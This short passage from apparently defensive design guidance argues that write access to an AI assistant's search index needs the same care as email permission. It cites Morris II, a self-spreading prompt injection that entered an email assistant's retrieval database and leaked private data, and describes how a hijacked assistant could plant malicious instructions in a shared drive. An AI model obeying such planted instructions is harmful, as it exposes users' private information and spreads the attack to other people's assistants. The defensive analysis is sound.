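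Permission to write to the index needs the same care as permission to send email. Help Net Security describes Morris II, a demonstration in which an emailed instruction entered an email assistant's retrieval database. The assistant then wrote new emails containing the same instruction and private information, so the attack could spread to other people's assistants. If the staff assistant can save documents to the shared drive it searches, a single hijack can add documents with malicious instructions that the assistant could retrieve for any later question.
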